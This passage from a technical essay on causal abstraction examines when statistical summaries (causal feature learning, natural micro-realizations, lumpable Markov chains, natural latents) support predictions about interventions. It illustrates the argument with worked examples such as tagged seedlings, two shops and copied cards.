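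Chalupka and colleagues tried this procedure on simulated images of this kind. They used the theorem to label the images by causal class, trained a neural network on the labels, and used the network to find the smallest change that would move an image to the other class. About 40% of the first attempts failed. After twenty rounds of testing the altered images and adding the results to the training data, about 6% failed, and the procedure had learned to ignore the vertical bar.

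The early failures probably came more from unfamiliar micro-states than from confounding. The researchers had generated the images from a model in which the theorem's conclusion holds, but the altered images could differ from anything in the training data. The same method also improved over successive rounds on handwritten digits labelled by human annotators, where there was no confounding.

In another simulation, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* looks for summaries of the cause and the effect at the same time. Chalupka and colleagues simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images, a quarter with only a horizontal bar, a quarter with only a vertical bar, a quarter with both and a quarter with neither. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other half were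 unaffected by the images but fired in a rhythm of their own half of the time. Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the neurons so that their order carried no information.

Their algorithm estimates how likely each response is after each image, then groups images with similar effects and responses with similar causes. It recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response (pulse, rhythm, both or neither). Clustering the recordings by similarity alone would have split each class of responses in two according to the rhythm of the unresponsive neurons, but the algorithm did not.

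This result supports the algorithm but does not test the theorem, because the researchers chose the images, so nothing confounded the images with the responses. They also acknowledge that they could design such a well-balanced set only because they already knew the relevant features.

Whether a summary is ambiguous depends on the effect of interest, as with total cholesterol. The presence of a vertical bar is unambiguous for the rhythm but ambiguous for the pulse, because the pulse has probability 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it does not.

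Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that this approach sometimes separates micro-states that there are practical reasons to merge, and sometimes merges micro-states that there are practical reasons to separate. For instance, it puts treatments with survival rates of 70.0% and 70.1% in different causal classes, although few patients would care about the difference. It also puts a cheap and an expensive treatment with equal survival rates in the same class, although many patients would care about the price. Including the price in Y would solve the second problem, but solving the first requires some tolerance for error.

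### Setting a summary in its usual way

If a summary does not screen off the micro-variables, its effect depends on the micro-realization. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, identify one micro-realization that makes setting and observing agree whenever the detailed variables are unconfounded. To set S to s, one draws the micro-state from P(x | s), its usual distribution when the summary is s. They call this the natural micro-realization. It gives

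P(y | do(s)) = the sum over x of P(y | do(x)) · P(x | s) = the sum over x of P(y | x) · P(x | s) = P(y | s).

The middle step holds because X and Y are unconfounded, and the last step holds because x determines s. The result resolves the question about confounding but leaves the summary as ambiguous as before. Its advantage is that it requires no detailed causal model, only the knowledge that X and Y are unconfounded.

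Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two identical shops, each selling two products. Suppose the products cost 1 and 3, and their sales are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. Both owners want to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold. The owner of shop A uses the natural micro-realization. The owner of shop B lets the cheap product sell as usual and advertises the expensive one until the total reaches the target.

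In the table, a shop usually sells 15 cheap items and 5 expensive ones, for a revenue of 30, and the owner wants to raise the number of items sold from 20 to 24. The last row is based on another case from the paper, in which a company expands into a new country where customers buy the same mix of products.

| How the total rises to 24 | Cheap items, on average | Expensive items, on average | Revenue | Extra revenue per extra item |
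|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural micro-realization (shop A) | 17 | 7 | 38 | 2 |
| More of the expensive product only (shop B) | 15 | 9 | 42 | 3 |
| More of both, in the usual proportions | 18 | 6 | 36 | 1.5 |

In records of undisturbed sales, revenue also rises by 2 for each extra item, because the two products contribute equally to variation in the total. The owner of shop A therefore finds no confounding. The owner of shop B finds a slope of 3 and concludes that something confounds total sales with revenue, although nothing confounds the sales of the individual products with revenue. Zhu and colleagues infer that whether a summary is confounded can't be determined without specifying the micro-realization. They also show that when the detailed variables are confounded, a suitable micro-realization can sometimes make the summaries appear unconfounded.

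The word "natural" may be too strong. An owner who plans to reach new customers of the same kind should expect 1.5 per item, not 2. The natural slope also depends on the distribution of the micro-states, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If the variance of the cheap product's sales were three times that of the expensive one's, the slope would fall to 1.5, even though neither price had changed. The term fits better in equilibrium thermodynamics, where the micro-states of a gas have the same distribution at a given volume and pressure whether somebody observed those values or set them.

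### Closure over time

A summary of a process can be both a cause and an effect, because its present value may influence its later ones. Let X now be a detailed process and Z its summary at each moment. Rosas and colleagues call Z informationally closed if its own past screens off the past of X from its future:

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

They call Z causally closed if two partitions are equivalent. The first groups detailed pasts that predict the same future of Z, and the second groups summarised pasts, meaning pasts of Z, in the same way. The detailed past then predicts the future of Z no better than the past of Z does.

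Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent for any summary of a stationary process with discrete values. The mutual information in the formula equals the difference between how much information the detailed classes and the summarised classes give about the future of Z. If this difference is zero, both sets of classes are minimal sufficient statistics for that future, so they must coincide.

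Both definitions use only the probabilities of the undisturbed process and do not contain do(), so the theorem connects two observational criteria. For example, the record of symbols from the two-state device is causally closed when taken as a summary of itself, even if forcing a symbol would not affect the next one. Rosas and colleagues also note that independent noise is causally closed, although it has no real causal structure.

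Even when the whole system is observed, setting a causally closed summary can be ambiguous. Consider a machine that cycles through four states, a, b, c and d, with a lamp that is on in a and b and off in c and d. (Rosas and colleagues use the same cycle for a different purpose.) The lamp's last two values determine the machine's state, so the lamp is informationally closed and therefore causally closed. But someone can switch the lamp on by moving the machine to either a or b. At the next step the lamp stays on if they chose a and goes off if they chose b, so setting the lamp is ambiguous. The lemma does not apply, because the intervention can create a history that never occurs in the undisturbed machine, such as a jump from d to b.

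A stricter property, strong lumpability, rules out this kind of ambiguity. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state. It is strongly lumpable if its summary is also a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities whatever distribution the detailed chain starts from. The following chain is strongly lumpable if we merge a and b:

| Present state | Probability that a is next | Probability that b is next | Probability that c is next |
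|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

States a and b have different transition probabilities, but both lead to c with probability 0.3. Someone who puts the system into either state can therefore predict the summary's next value without knowing which state it is. If b led to c with probability 0.6, the probability of reaching c would be 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which state was chosen. Strong lumpability is thus the same condition that a network of summaries needs at every arrow, applied at each time step.

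According to Rosas and colleagues, strong lumpability implies informational closure for stationary Markov chains that can reach every state from every other and do not cycle through their states with a fixed period. The converse holds if the summary is itself a Markov chain. The lamp is not a Markov chain, because its present value alone does not predict the next.

A chain is weakly lumpable if its summary is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. Rosas and colleagues give an example with four states, in which 1 and 2 have the summary A while 3 and 4 have the summary B. From states 1 and 3, the chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the summary behaves like a series of fair coin flips. Yet the present state determines the next summary exactly, since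 1 and 3 lead to A while 2 and 4 lead to B. (The paper's text has 1 and 4 leading to A, which does not match its table of probabilities.)

If an intervention sets the summary to A by choosing state 1 or 2 at random, the next value is A half of the time, as in the undisturbed process. If it always chooses state 1, the next value is always A. This weakly lumpable summary therefore gives correct predictions for the natural micro-realization but not for all others, whereas a strongly lumpable summary gives correct predictions for every micro-realization.

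A Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, offers an example with many micro-variables. Each of its neurons has the value 1 or −1, and the connections between them store several patterns of activity. Rosas and colleagues summarise the network by its overlap with each stored pattern, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an exact opposite. Because of the way the connections encode the patterns,

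input to neuron j = the sum over patterns of (value of j in the pattern) · (overlap with the pattern).

The probabilities of the next state depend only on these inputs. Two states with the same overlaps therefore have the same distribution over next states, even if they differ in many neurons. Because this follows from the network's equations and not from recorded activity, it also holds for states set by an intervention.

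## How a perfect statistical summary can fail under intervention

A summary can screen off the micro-variables from an outcome exactly and still be a poor guide to action. Suppose a nursery sells seedlings, half of them in rich soil and half in poor soil, and ties a tag to every pot with rich soil. A gardener who does not know what the tags mean waters half of the seedlings, which she picks at random. Let A be 1 if she waters a seedling, B be 1 if its pot has a tag, and H be 1 if its soil is rich. A and H are independent, B = H, and nobody records H. The probability that a seedling flowers is

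P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4H.

In the gardener's records, the sum S = A + B predicts flowering as well as the pair (A, B) does. The probability of flowering is 0.1 when S is 0 and 0.9 when S is 2. When S is 1 it is 0.5, whether the seedling has water or a tag. S is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic, and it keeps all 0.27 bits of information that A and B share with Y.

But tying a tag to a pot does not enrich the soil. If the gardener sets both A and B herself, H still equals 1 with probability 0.5, so the probability of flowering becomes 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.4A. A seedling with only a tag then has a 0.3 probability of flowering, and a seedling with only water has a 0.7 probability, even though S is 1 for both. The table also includes a version in which the coefficient of H is 0.41.

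| Water (A) | Tag (B) | S | Seen (H adds 0.4) | Set (H adds 0.4) | Seen (H adds 0.41) | Set (H adds 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.305 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.705 |

In the original version, the observational classes depend on S and the causal classes depend only on water, so neither partition coarsens the other. Chalupka and colleagues built one numerical model of this kind and another in which the observational classes merge micro-states with different effects.

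The gardener could easily miss the problem even if she experimented on S. If she sets S to 1 by choosing at random between water and a tag, half of the seedlings flower, as in her records. She would notice a discrepancy only if she also set S to 0 or 2, or looked at water and tags separately.

### Why a near tie is just as misleading

When H adds 0.41, the tie breaks and the four micro-states give different probabilities, so each forms its own observational class. The causal partition is then a coarsening of the observational one, consistent with the Causal Coarsening Theorem. However, S loses only 0.000036 of the 0.274 bits of information about Y, while the effects of the two ways of setting S to 1 still differ by 0.4.

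Few researchers would notice this loss. With a conventional test (5% significance and 80% power), it takes about 39,000 seedlings in each of the two groups to tell 0.51 from 0.50. Each group is a quarter of the total, so the gardener would need about 157,000 records. An experiment that set both micro-states would need only about 21 seedlings per micro-state to detect the difference between 0.305 and 0.705.

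If the coefficient of H is 0.4 + ε for some small ε, the loss is about 0.36ε² bits. Halving ε quarters the loss and quadruples the number of records needed, but the causal gap stays at 0.4. A method that gives up some predictive accuracy to save memory would select S even with unlimited data. Recording A and B separately takes half a bit more memory than recording S, so the information bottleneck selects S over the full pair unless β exceeds about 14,000.

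If nothing confounded the micro-variables with Y, the approximation would be harmless, because an observed gap of 0.01 would also be a causal gap of 0.01. With confounding, the causal gap can be as large as the observed gap plus the amounts by which confounding shifts the two predictions. In the perturbed example, confounding shifts each prediction by 0.205, in opposite directions. A researcher with good reason to think that confounding shifts no prediction by more than 0.02 could still conclude that the causal gap is at most 0.05. Such a limit on confounding is more useful than measuring more precisely how much S predicts.

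### What "almost all" is worth

Besides the theorem described earlier, Chalupka and colleagues prove a simpler version that does not hold the observational partition fixed. It states that, among all models of the relevant shape, those whose causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational partition have volume zero. This version avoids the gap in the main proof, but it guarantees very little. In almost all models of this shape, no two micro-states predict the same distribution, so every observational class has a single member, and any partition is a coarsening of that one. The theorem then does not reduce the number of experiments needed, because testing one micro-state per class means testing every micro-state.

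To save experiments, one has to merge micro-states whose predictions are nearly equal, and near ties are common. If the coefficient of H were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.5, an exact tie would have probability zero, but the coefficient would have a 4% chance of landing within 0.01 of the value that produces a tie. With enough micro-states, near ties are unavoidable. Among any 101, at least two must predict probabilities of flowering within 0.01 of each other, because all the probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Those two need not have similar effects.

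Statisticians have made the same criticism of faithfulness, which also rests on the argument that exact violations have volume zero. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, examine how much of the space of models lies close to a violation. They consider linear models with Gaussian noise in which each coefficient is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. In their simplest example, X₁ affects X₃ both directly and through X₂, and the covariance of X₁ and X₃ is

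direct effect + (effect of X₁ on X₂) · (effect of X₂ on X₃).

If both indirect steps are 0.5 and the direct effect is −0.25, the covariance is zero even though X₁ affects X₃ by both routes. If the direct effect is −0.26, the covariance is −0.01, which a researcher with limited data could mistake for zero.

Uhler and colleagues generated random models with ten variables, each directly linked to about two others on average. They counted a model as close to a violation if any correlation that should not be zero, including correlations conditional on other variables, was smaller in magnitude than a threshold λ. Nearly all the models met this criterion at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so it takes on the order of 10,000 records to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero, and a million for 0.001.

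Weak causes account for only some of these cases. When the links form a tree, there is only one route between any two variables, so effects cannot cancel. A near violation requires a weak link or a chain of links whose coefficients have a small product, so excluding small coefficients helps greatly. When there are many routes between the same variables, excluding small coefficients makes hardly any difference, because strong effects can also cancel, as the large effects of water and soil do in the seedlings. The exact violations form surfaces in the space of coefficients. Simulations in the 2012 follow-up, *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing*, indicate that irregular points on these surfaces affect how much of the space lies near the surfaces.

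These percentages may overstate the practical risk. A ten-variable model has up to 11,520 such correlations, and a single small one is enough for the model to count as a near violation, even if it involves variables of no interest. Uhler and colleagues found that checking only directly linked variables, and conditioning on fewer others, lowered the proportion of near violations slightly. They also acknowledge that the result depends on how the coefficients are drawn. The proportion would fall if values near −1 and 1 had more weight and rise if values near zero did. Real systems can also be tuned so that effects cancel. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in all weather, so the indoor temperature barely correlates with the outdoor temperature, even though the weather would strongly affect the room if the heating were off.

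More data helps in any case that is not an exact tie, but no fixed number of records is enough for every such case, because a case can always be closer to a tie. Statisticians call a method pointwise consistent if it eventually gets each case right, and uniformly consistent if a single sample size can make the risk of error small in all cases at once. Many methods for discovering causes are only pointwise consistent under faithfulness.

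One response is to allow the method to return no answer in some cases. Peter Spirtes and Jiji Zhang proposed k-triangle-faithfulness, a weaker condition under which a method can be uniformly consistent for some features of the causal structure but must sometimes return "undecidable". *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) compares how often models violate this condition and the stricter one that Uhler and colleagues studied. A similar rule would suit merging micro-states. If the observed difference between micro-states is within the noise and confounding is possible, the records do not show whether their effects are equal, so the researcher can either run an experiment or leave them separate.

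### Four causes of failure

The problem with the tags is **hidden confounding**, because rich soil causes both the tag and the flowers. Recording the soil would not reveal it, since tags never occur on poor soil. Within each type of soil, S is A plus a constant, so it still predicts as well as A and B together. If the nursery sometimes tagged the wrong pots, recording the soil could reveal the problem, just as recording disease severity would for drugs A and B.

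**Selection** can mislead even when nothing confounds the cause with the outcome. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 patients to each of two drugs, and 20 die on the first drug and 60 on the second. A registry includes everyone except 50 of the patients who died on the second drug, perhaps because its clinics rarely report deaths. The survival rate in the registry is 80% for both drugs (80 out of 100 and 40 out of 50). A summary that merges the drugs therefore loses no information about survival in the registry, even though three times as many patients died on the second drug in the trial. Measuring more about each registered patient would not necessarily help, because the bias comes from the patients who are missing.

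**Interventions outside the observed support** produce micro-states that never occur in the records. The two dials always agreed, so the records would have looked the same whichever dial controlled the lamp, and could not be used to predict what would happen if someone set the dials to different positions.

A summary that does not screen off the micro-variables can fail when an intervention produces a micro-realization unlike the observed one. This happened in shop B, where the owner reached the sales target with a product mix that was unusual for that total. People often don't notice that a summary fails to screen off the micro-variables, because nobody recorded them.

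The natural micro-realization avoids this, but Zhu and colleagues note that it can be unclear how to carry it out. They also describe a deterministic alternative that shifts the micro-variables and can produce the same slope. Neither helps much if an owner wants to sell more of only one product.

Dealing with confounding requires randomisation or a record of the common cause, and dealing with selection requires data on the missing cases. Predicting the effect of creating an unfamiliar micro-state requires testing it or knowing the mechanism. When the mix is likely to change, the modeller should record it or use the summary only for interventions that preserve it.

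### The causal hierarchy theorem

The gardener's records also fit a different model. Suppose the tags contain fertiliser and the soil makes no difference, so that

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4B.

This model gives the same joint distribution of A, B and Y as the first. But setting S to 1 now makes a seedling flower with probability 0.5, whether the gardener uses water or a tag, so S is no longer ambiguous. No number of records can show which model is true.

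Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which generalises this point to Pearl's three levels. For almost all structural causal models, there is another model with the same observational distribution that gives a different result for at least one intervention. Likewise, there is almost always another model that gives the same results for every intervention but a different result for some counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues connect the theorem to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

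Even given the theorem, observational data can limit the possible results of an intervention. A quarter of the gardener's seedlings have a tag but no water, and half of those flower. If she put every seedling in that state, nothing would change for this quarter, so at least 12.5% of all the seedlings would flower. The other three quarters might all flower or all fail, so the proportion could be as high as 87.5%. Without further assumptions, the records cannot narrow this range, which includes both the first model's 30% and the second model's 50%. The records give a single value only if every recorded case is already in the state one wants to set, and they then contain no information about any other state.

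The amount of missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which interventional answers require a longer description than observational ones, and the gap grows with n² even with unlimited observational data. The observational answers can have a description of constant length. This is a worst case, so the gap may be smaller in typical systems.

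Using a more flexible model does not prevent this failure either. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), for almost any true model, a causal model built from neural networks can reproduce the observational distribution perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions. If the networks must also respect the true causal graph, their answers can be correct under some conditions.

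The hierarchy theorem and the Causal Coarsening Theorem are compatible, although each makes a claim about almost all models. The coarsening theorem is about which micro-states have the same effect, not what that effect is. With a coefficient of 0.41 for either soil or tags, each of the four micro-states predicts a different probability, and both models satisfy the coarsening theorem but give different effects for a tag. Chalupka and colleagues point out that observational data alone generally cannot determine the causal partition, which is why their procedure includes experiments.

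The hierarchy theorem also doesn't contradict the result for unconfounded data, because that result adds an assumption. If the gardener knows that nothing confounds A and B with Y, she can reject the first model, and S is then a correct guide to intervention. If she knows instead that tags have no effect and that she watered at random, she can reject the second model. She can then work out from the records, without an experiment, the effect of setting both variables. The proportion of seedlings that flower is 0.3 without water and 0.7 with it, which is correct in the first model. Bareinboim and colleagues use causal graphs to encode such knowledge, and give rules for deciding when a graph and the available data are enough to answer an interventional question.

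The same records support opposite conclusions about S, depending on the assumption. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, show that we cannot expect to learn from statistics which assumption is right. Their main theorem is about inferring counterfactuals from interventions. The models in which experimental data determine the answer to every counterfactual question form a "meagre" set, a topological counterpart of volume zero, and no amount of data could confirm that the true model belongs to it. This holds even if we know the order in which the variables occur. They add that when hidden confounders are possible, observational data alone never determine the model.

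Support for the assumption must therefore come from outside the joint distribution. The gardener knows that she chose at random which seedlings to water. She could also ask the nursery what the tags mean, or move a few tags and see what happens.

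## Whether a natural latent can be intervened on

Mediation and redundancy, the two conditions that define a natural latent, are properties of a joint distribution, so, like the gardener's records, they don't determine what an intervention would do. A single copied bit is an example.

Suppose two cards each carry a bit and a serial number. The bits always match and are equally likely to be 0 or 1, while the serial numbers are random and independent. X₁ is everything on the first card, and X₂ is everything on the second. The bit is an exact natural latent because either card reveals it and, once we know it, neither card helps us predict anything more about the other.

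At least three causal stories produce this distribution:

- A clerk flips a coin and writes the result on both cards.
- The clerk writes the result on the first card only, and a colleague copies it from there onto the second.
- The clerk writes the result on the second card only, and a colleague copies it from there onto the first.

Now someone writes 1 on the first card before anyone copies from it, overriding whatever the clerk or the colleague would have written. The second card then shows 1 with probability 1/2 in the first and third stories, and with certainty in the second. The table gives the probability that the cards match after this and other interventions.

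| Intervention | Coin written on both | First card copied to second | Second card copied to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write 1 on the first card | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Write 1 on the second card | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Write 1 on both cards | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bit is equally natural in all three stories, so its naturality cannot tell us which column is correct.

The diagrams in the theory can look causal. Wentworth and Lorell draw mediation with arrows from the latent to the observables, and redundancy with arrows from each observable to the latent. Both diagrams are correct for the bit, so if the arrows stood for causes, the bit would cause the cards and the cards would cause the bit. But Wentworth and Lorell take the joint distribution as given and use each diagram only to state how it factorises. The mediation diagram therefore holds even for variables that are all independent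 of one another.

### What the translation theorem carries over

Suppose Alice believes the first story and Bob believes the second. Alice's latent is the coin, and Bob's is the bit on the first card. The translation theorem guarantees that each can work out the value of the other's latent exactly, but not that the two latents play the same causal role. If they want the second card to show 1, Bob will suggest overwriting the first card, and Alice will expect that to have no effect on the second.

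A commenter on the post version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper observes that the agents' latents stay linked as they learn more about the observables. This is true when the theorem's conditions hold exactly, because learning only rules out possibilities. But an intervention can add a possibility. For example, overwriting the first card can produce a 1 next to a 0, a pair that both agents gave probability zero.

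Alice and Bob could settle the matter by experiment. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* suggests this for agents whose predictions differ, but Alice and Bob make identical predictions about untouched cards, so they would have to overwrite one. If they write 1 on the first card and the second shows 0, Bob is wrong. If the second card shows 1 in all ten trials, that is strong evidence against Alice, because the probability of that result is 1 in 1,024 if she is right.

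A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposed a distance measure that takes interventions into account. The commenter reasons that people want abstractions in order to control the world, so similar abstractions should recommend similar policies. By this standard, Alice's and Bob's models are far apart, even though the divergence between their distributions is zero.

### Setting one copy or all of them

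The meaning of "set the bit to 1" is unclear when we read the bit from two cards. If we overwrite only the first card, the cards may disagree, and the latent has no clear value. Overwriting both cards avoids this, but it intervenes on X₁ and X₂ together. It has the same result in all three stories because it overrides whatever linked the cards.

Xia and Bareinboim's method draws from the usual mix of micro-states. Every recorded pair with the value 1 has a 1 on both cards, so the method amounts to overwriting both cards. This gives a definite answer about anything that later reads the cards, but it doesn't help someone who can reach only one of them.

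More copies give more ways to set the bit. Suppose the clerk writes the result of the coin flip on 100 cards, we define the bit as the majority value, and a machine later reads one card at random. If nobody intervenes, the majority predicts the machine's reading perfectly. If somebody writes 1 on 51 of the cards and leaves the rest alone, the majority is certain to be 1, but the machine reads 1 with probability 0.51 + 0.49 · 0.5 = 0.755. Writing 1 on all 100 cards raises this to 1. The majority is therefore an ambiguous summary, because the effect of setting it to 1 depends on how many cards are overwritten.

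One could object that writing on 51 cards only corrupts some of the copies without setting the bit. This risks the circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues warn about, because "setting the bit changes every copy" would then be true by definition. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well-defined if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. Overwriting the first card meets this standard if we want to know how the first card affects the second, but not if we want to know how "the bit" affects something that reads both.

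### Why temperature is easier to set

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is temperature, which seems to escape these difficulties because people set it every day. Suppose an insulated box holds ten equal chunks of gas at 300 K, and somebody heats one of them to 400 K. For a moment redundancy fails, because one chunk indicates 400 K and the others 300 K. Collisions then spread the extra energy, and all ten settle at 310 K. Heating a different chunk to 400 K, or every chunk by 10 K, would have led to the same result.

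Unlike the cards, the gas restores its own copies. A change to any chunk reaches all the others, whereas a change to a card travels in one direction at most. Once the gas has settled, its temperature depends only on how much energy somebody added, not where. In the insulated box, a model of temperature would cover even Beckers and colleagues' example of superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but only for effects that occur after the gas has settled. Before then, wax next to the heated chunk might melt, depending on where the heat went.

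But the ability to restore copies comes from the physics of the box, not from the naturality of temperature. If the box instead had thin metal walls and stood in a large tank of water at 300 K, the heated chunk would cool back to 300 K and the other chunks would end up no warmer than before. The tank, like the clerk's coin, is a common cause that fixes every copy. If we are equally unsure of the temperature in the two cases, undisturbed chunks have almost the same joint distribution in both boxes. Temperature is then equally natural in both, even though heating one chunk has a lasting effect only in the insulated box.

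The order of events in time can also supply the missing information. Wentworth and Lorell expect a quantity that a process conserves to be a natural latent between its initial and later states. Changing the initial energy of an insulated gas changes its later energy but not the other way round, as in the story where the colleague copies the first card. We can rely on this if the conservation law holds for every starting state, including those that somebody sets up.

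### Wentworth's medical sensor

Wentworth had earlier studied what a summary implies about interventions. *Causal Abstraction Toy Model* describes a medical sensor that measures a constant quantity X, such as a physiological parameter, several times with independent errors. The sensor averages the readings and displays the result, Y, which includes a little more error from starting and stopping the device. Wentworth replaces the separate readings with a single node M and asks which queries the simplified model answers the same way as the detailed one.

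If M is just the average, every intervention on the smaller model works, whether we set X, M or Y. Setting M corresponds to many possible settings of the individual readings, but they all have the same effect on Y. An observational query fails, however, because the average may not keep all the information the readings contain about X.

For example, suppose there are three readings of X, each with an error equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Readings of 9.2, 10 and 10.8 have the same average as three readings of 10, but the first set implies that X is between 9.8 and 10.2, while the second implies only that it is between 9 and 11. Here the observational criterion requires a more detailed summary than the interventional one, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

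Wentworth's remedy is to make M keep the information relevant to X as well as to Y. In this example, M becomes the average together with the smallest and largest readings. (If the errors are normal with known variance and the number of readings is fixed, the average alone is enough.) He then adds the individual readings back into the model as children of M, so that he can also use the model to answer questions about them.

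| Query | M is the average | M also keeps what is relevant to X, with the readings as its children |
|---|---|---|
| Set X, M or Y | Works | Works |
| Predict Y from the readings | Works | Works |
| Infer X from the readings | Can fail | Works |
| Predict one reading from X or Y | Not in the model | Works |
| Set one reading | Not in the model | Fails |

The last row has the same structure as the cards. Raising one of the three readings by 3 raises the displayed result by 1 on average. In the revised model, the readings are children of M, so changing one has no effect on Y. The arrows from M to the readings give correct predictions but misstate the effects of intervening on a reading. Wentworth acknowledges this and says one must intervene on M instead.

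The revised node, M, still supports the same queries if the sensor is part of a larger system, because anything further away is connected to the readings only through X and Y. Wentworth says that, in general, a summary node must keep the information relevant to its Markov blanket.

A commenter asked Wentworth whether by "counterfactuals" he meant interventions. Wentworth replied that he had "a habit of not distinguishing between the two", and that the difference rarely matters for his problems as long as one has a structural model. This is reasonable for the sensor, since one can answer both kinds of question using the equations of a structural model. But the theory of natural latents assumes only a joint distribution, which is generally not enough to answer either kind.

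His other posts show the emphasis moving towards information. *What is Abstraction?* describes keeping a few summary statistics of a gas and discarding the particles. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* generalizes this to keeping whatever is relevant to things far away. For example, someone planning the Los Angeles end of a drive from San Francisco can ignore most details of the San Francisco end, but not the choice of highway or the rough arrival time. We can't tell from this criterion what would happen if somebody changed the highway.

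In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth also tried to apply Beckers and Halpern's interventional definitions to one of his standard examples, a fluid as a summary of many particles. He offered it as a counterexample to their conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive, but later withdrew it because the fluid model is not even a τ-abstraction of the particles. He concluded that τ-abstraction applies less widely than he had thought. He proposed another counterexample, in which a variable permutation scrambles a list and the summary model unscrambles it, but did not prove that it works. The fluid example suggests that a summary can be very useful for prediction and still fail a strict interventional definition, though it could also be taken to show that the definition is too strict.

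### Do predictive categories make bad causes?

*Predictive Categories Make Bad Causal Variables*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often mistake a label for a cause. For example, "desert" and "rainforest" are names for patterns in the weather, and a detailed model of air pressure, temperature and density contains no climate variable. A graph in which geography determines climate and climate determines weather wrongly suggests that somebody could change the climate without changing the geography.

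The post contrasts climate with rocket software in which a programmer has typed the value of gravity separately everywhere it is used. No single variable holds the value, and changing only one copy would make the program inconsistent. But finding and replacing every copy is a well-defined operation that doesn't disturb the rest of the program, so the post accepts gravity as a causal variable. For someone who does not know the value, it is also a natural latent over the places where it appears. The cards that the clerk fills in from one coin have the same structure.

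Personality is the post's hardest case. We infer someone's personality from past behaviour and use it to predict future behaviour. The post argues that saying personality causes the regularities in this behaviour amounts to saying that the regularities cause themselves. It warns that people who make this mistake may try to change a personality by adjusting the behaviour they inferred it from.

A long reply in the comments defends such variables, arguing that a causal claim can be meaningful even if nobody can carry out the intervention. Pearl defends the same position for obesity in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. The reply also rejects the charge of circularity. If personality affects behaviour at two times, the earlier behaviour is evidence about personality, and personality predicts the later behaviour, without any arrow from behaviour to personality. According to the reply, correlated variables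 probably share causes, and one can add those causes into a single underlying factor, especially if the causes affect the variables uniformly.

The reply is right about circularity, but its graph supports the post's practical warning. If personality is a common cause of behaviour on both days, making someone talk more today does not make them talk more tomorrow. If habits form through repetition, today's behaviour partly causes tomorrow's, so making someone talk more today could make them talk more tomorrow. A personality questionnaire might give the same results in either case.

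The condition about uniform effects also matters more than the reply suggests. Suppose two independent traits, C₁ and C₂, affect how much people talk at work and at home:

talking at work = 2C₁ + C₂ + noise, and talking at home = C₁ + 2C₂ + noise.

The two behaviours correlate, so one could call C₁ + C₂ "extraversion". But raising extraversion by 1 through C₁ adds 2 to talking at work, while raising it through C₂ adds only 1. If the coefficients were equal, the effect would be the same either way, but the correlation doesn't show whether they are. The post's writer and the commenter agree that such categories are useful for prediction and differ mainly over how readily to treat them as causes.

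### Requiring naturality under intervention

One repair is to require a latent to remain natural when people intervene. If somebody sets the bit on the first card at random, the cards still match only in the story where the colleague copies the first card onto the second. If somebody sets the second card at random instead, the cards still match only in the third story. None of the three stories passes both tests, whereas the insulated gas, once it has settled, passes the corresponding test for every chunk. The requirement therefore has to specify which interventions matter.

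An interventional test must also consider different settings together. Suppose a clerk wrote the result of a coin flip on two cards, and we define the latent as the bit on the first card. If somebody intervenes and always writes 1 on the first card, the latent is constant. It can then be "computed" from the second card without looking at it, and the two cards are independent, so both conditions for a natural latent hold exactly. The same is true if somebody always writes 0. We can see that the second card no longer reveals the latent only when we combine the two regimes.

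*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives a theorem about a mixture of several distributions over the same observables, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on. The rule that assigns the latent to the observables stays fixed. If the latent is natural over the mixture and remains so when the weights change, it is natural over every component. The original motivation was to explain what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property. The post does not mention interventions, so treating each regime as a component extends its argument.

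The half of the theorem about redundancy is sound and does not require changing the weights. The redundancy error of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors of its components, so

error in component j ≤ (error in the mixture) / αⱼ.

For a latent that the observables jointly determine, this error is its conditional entropy given one observable.

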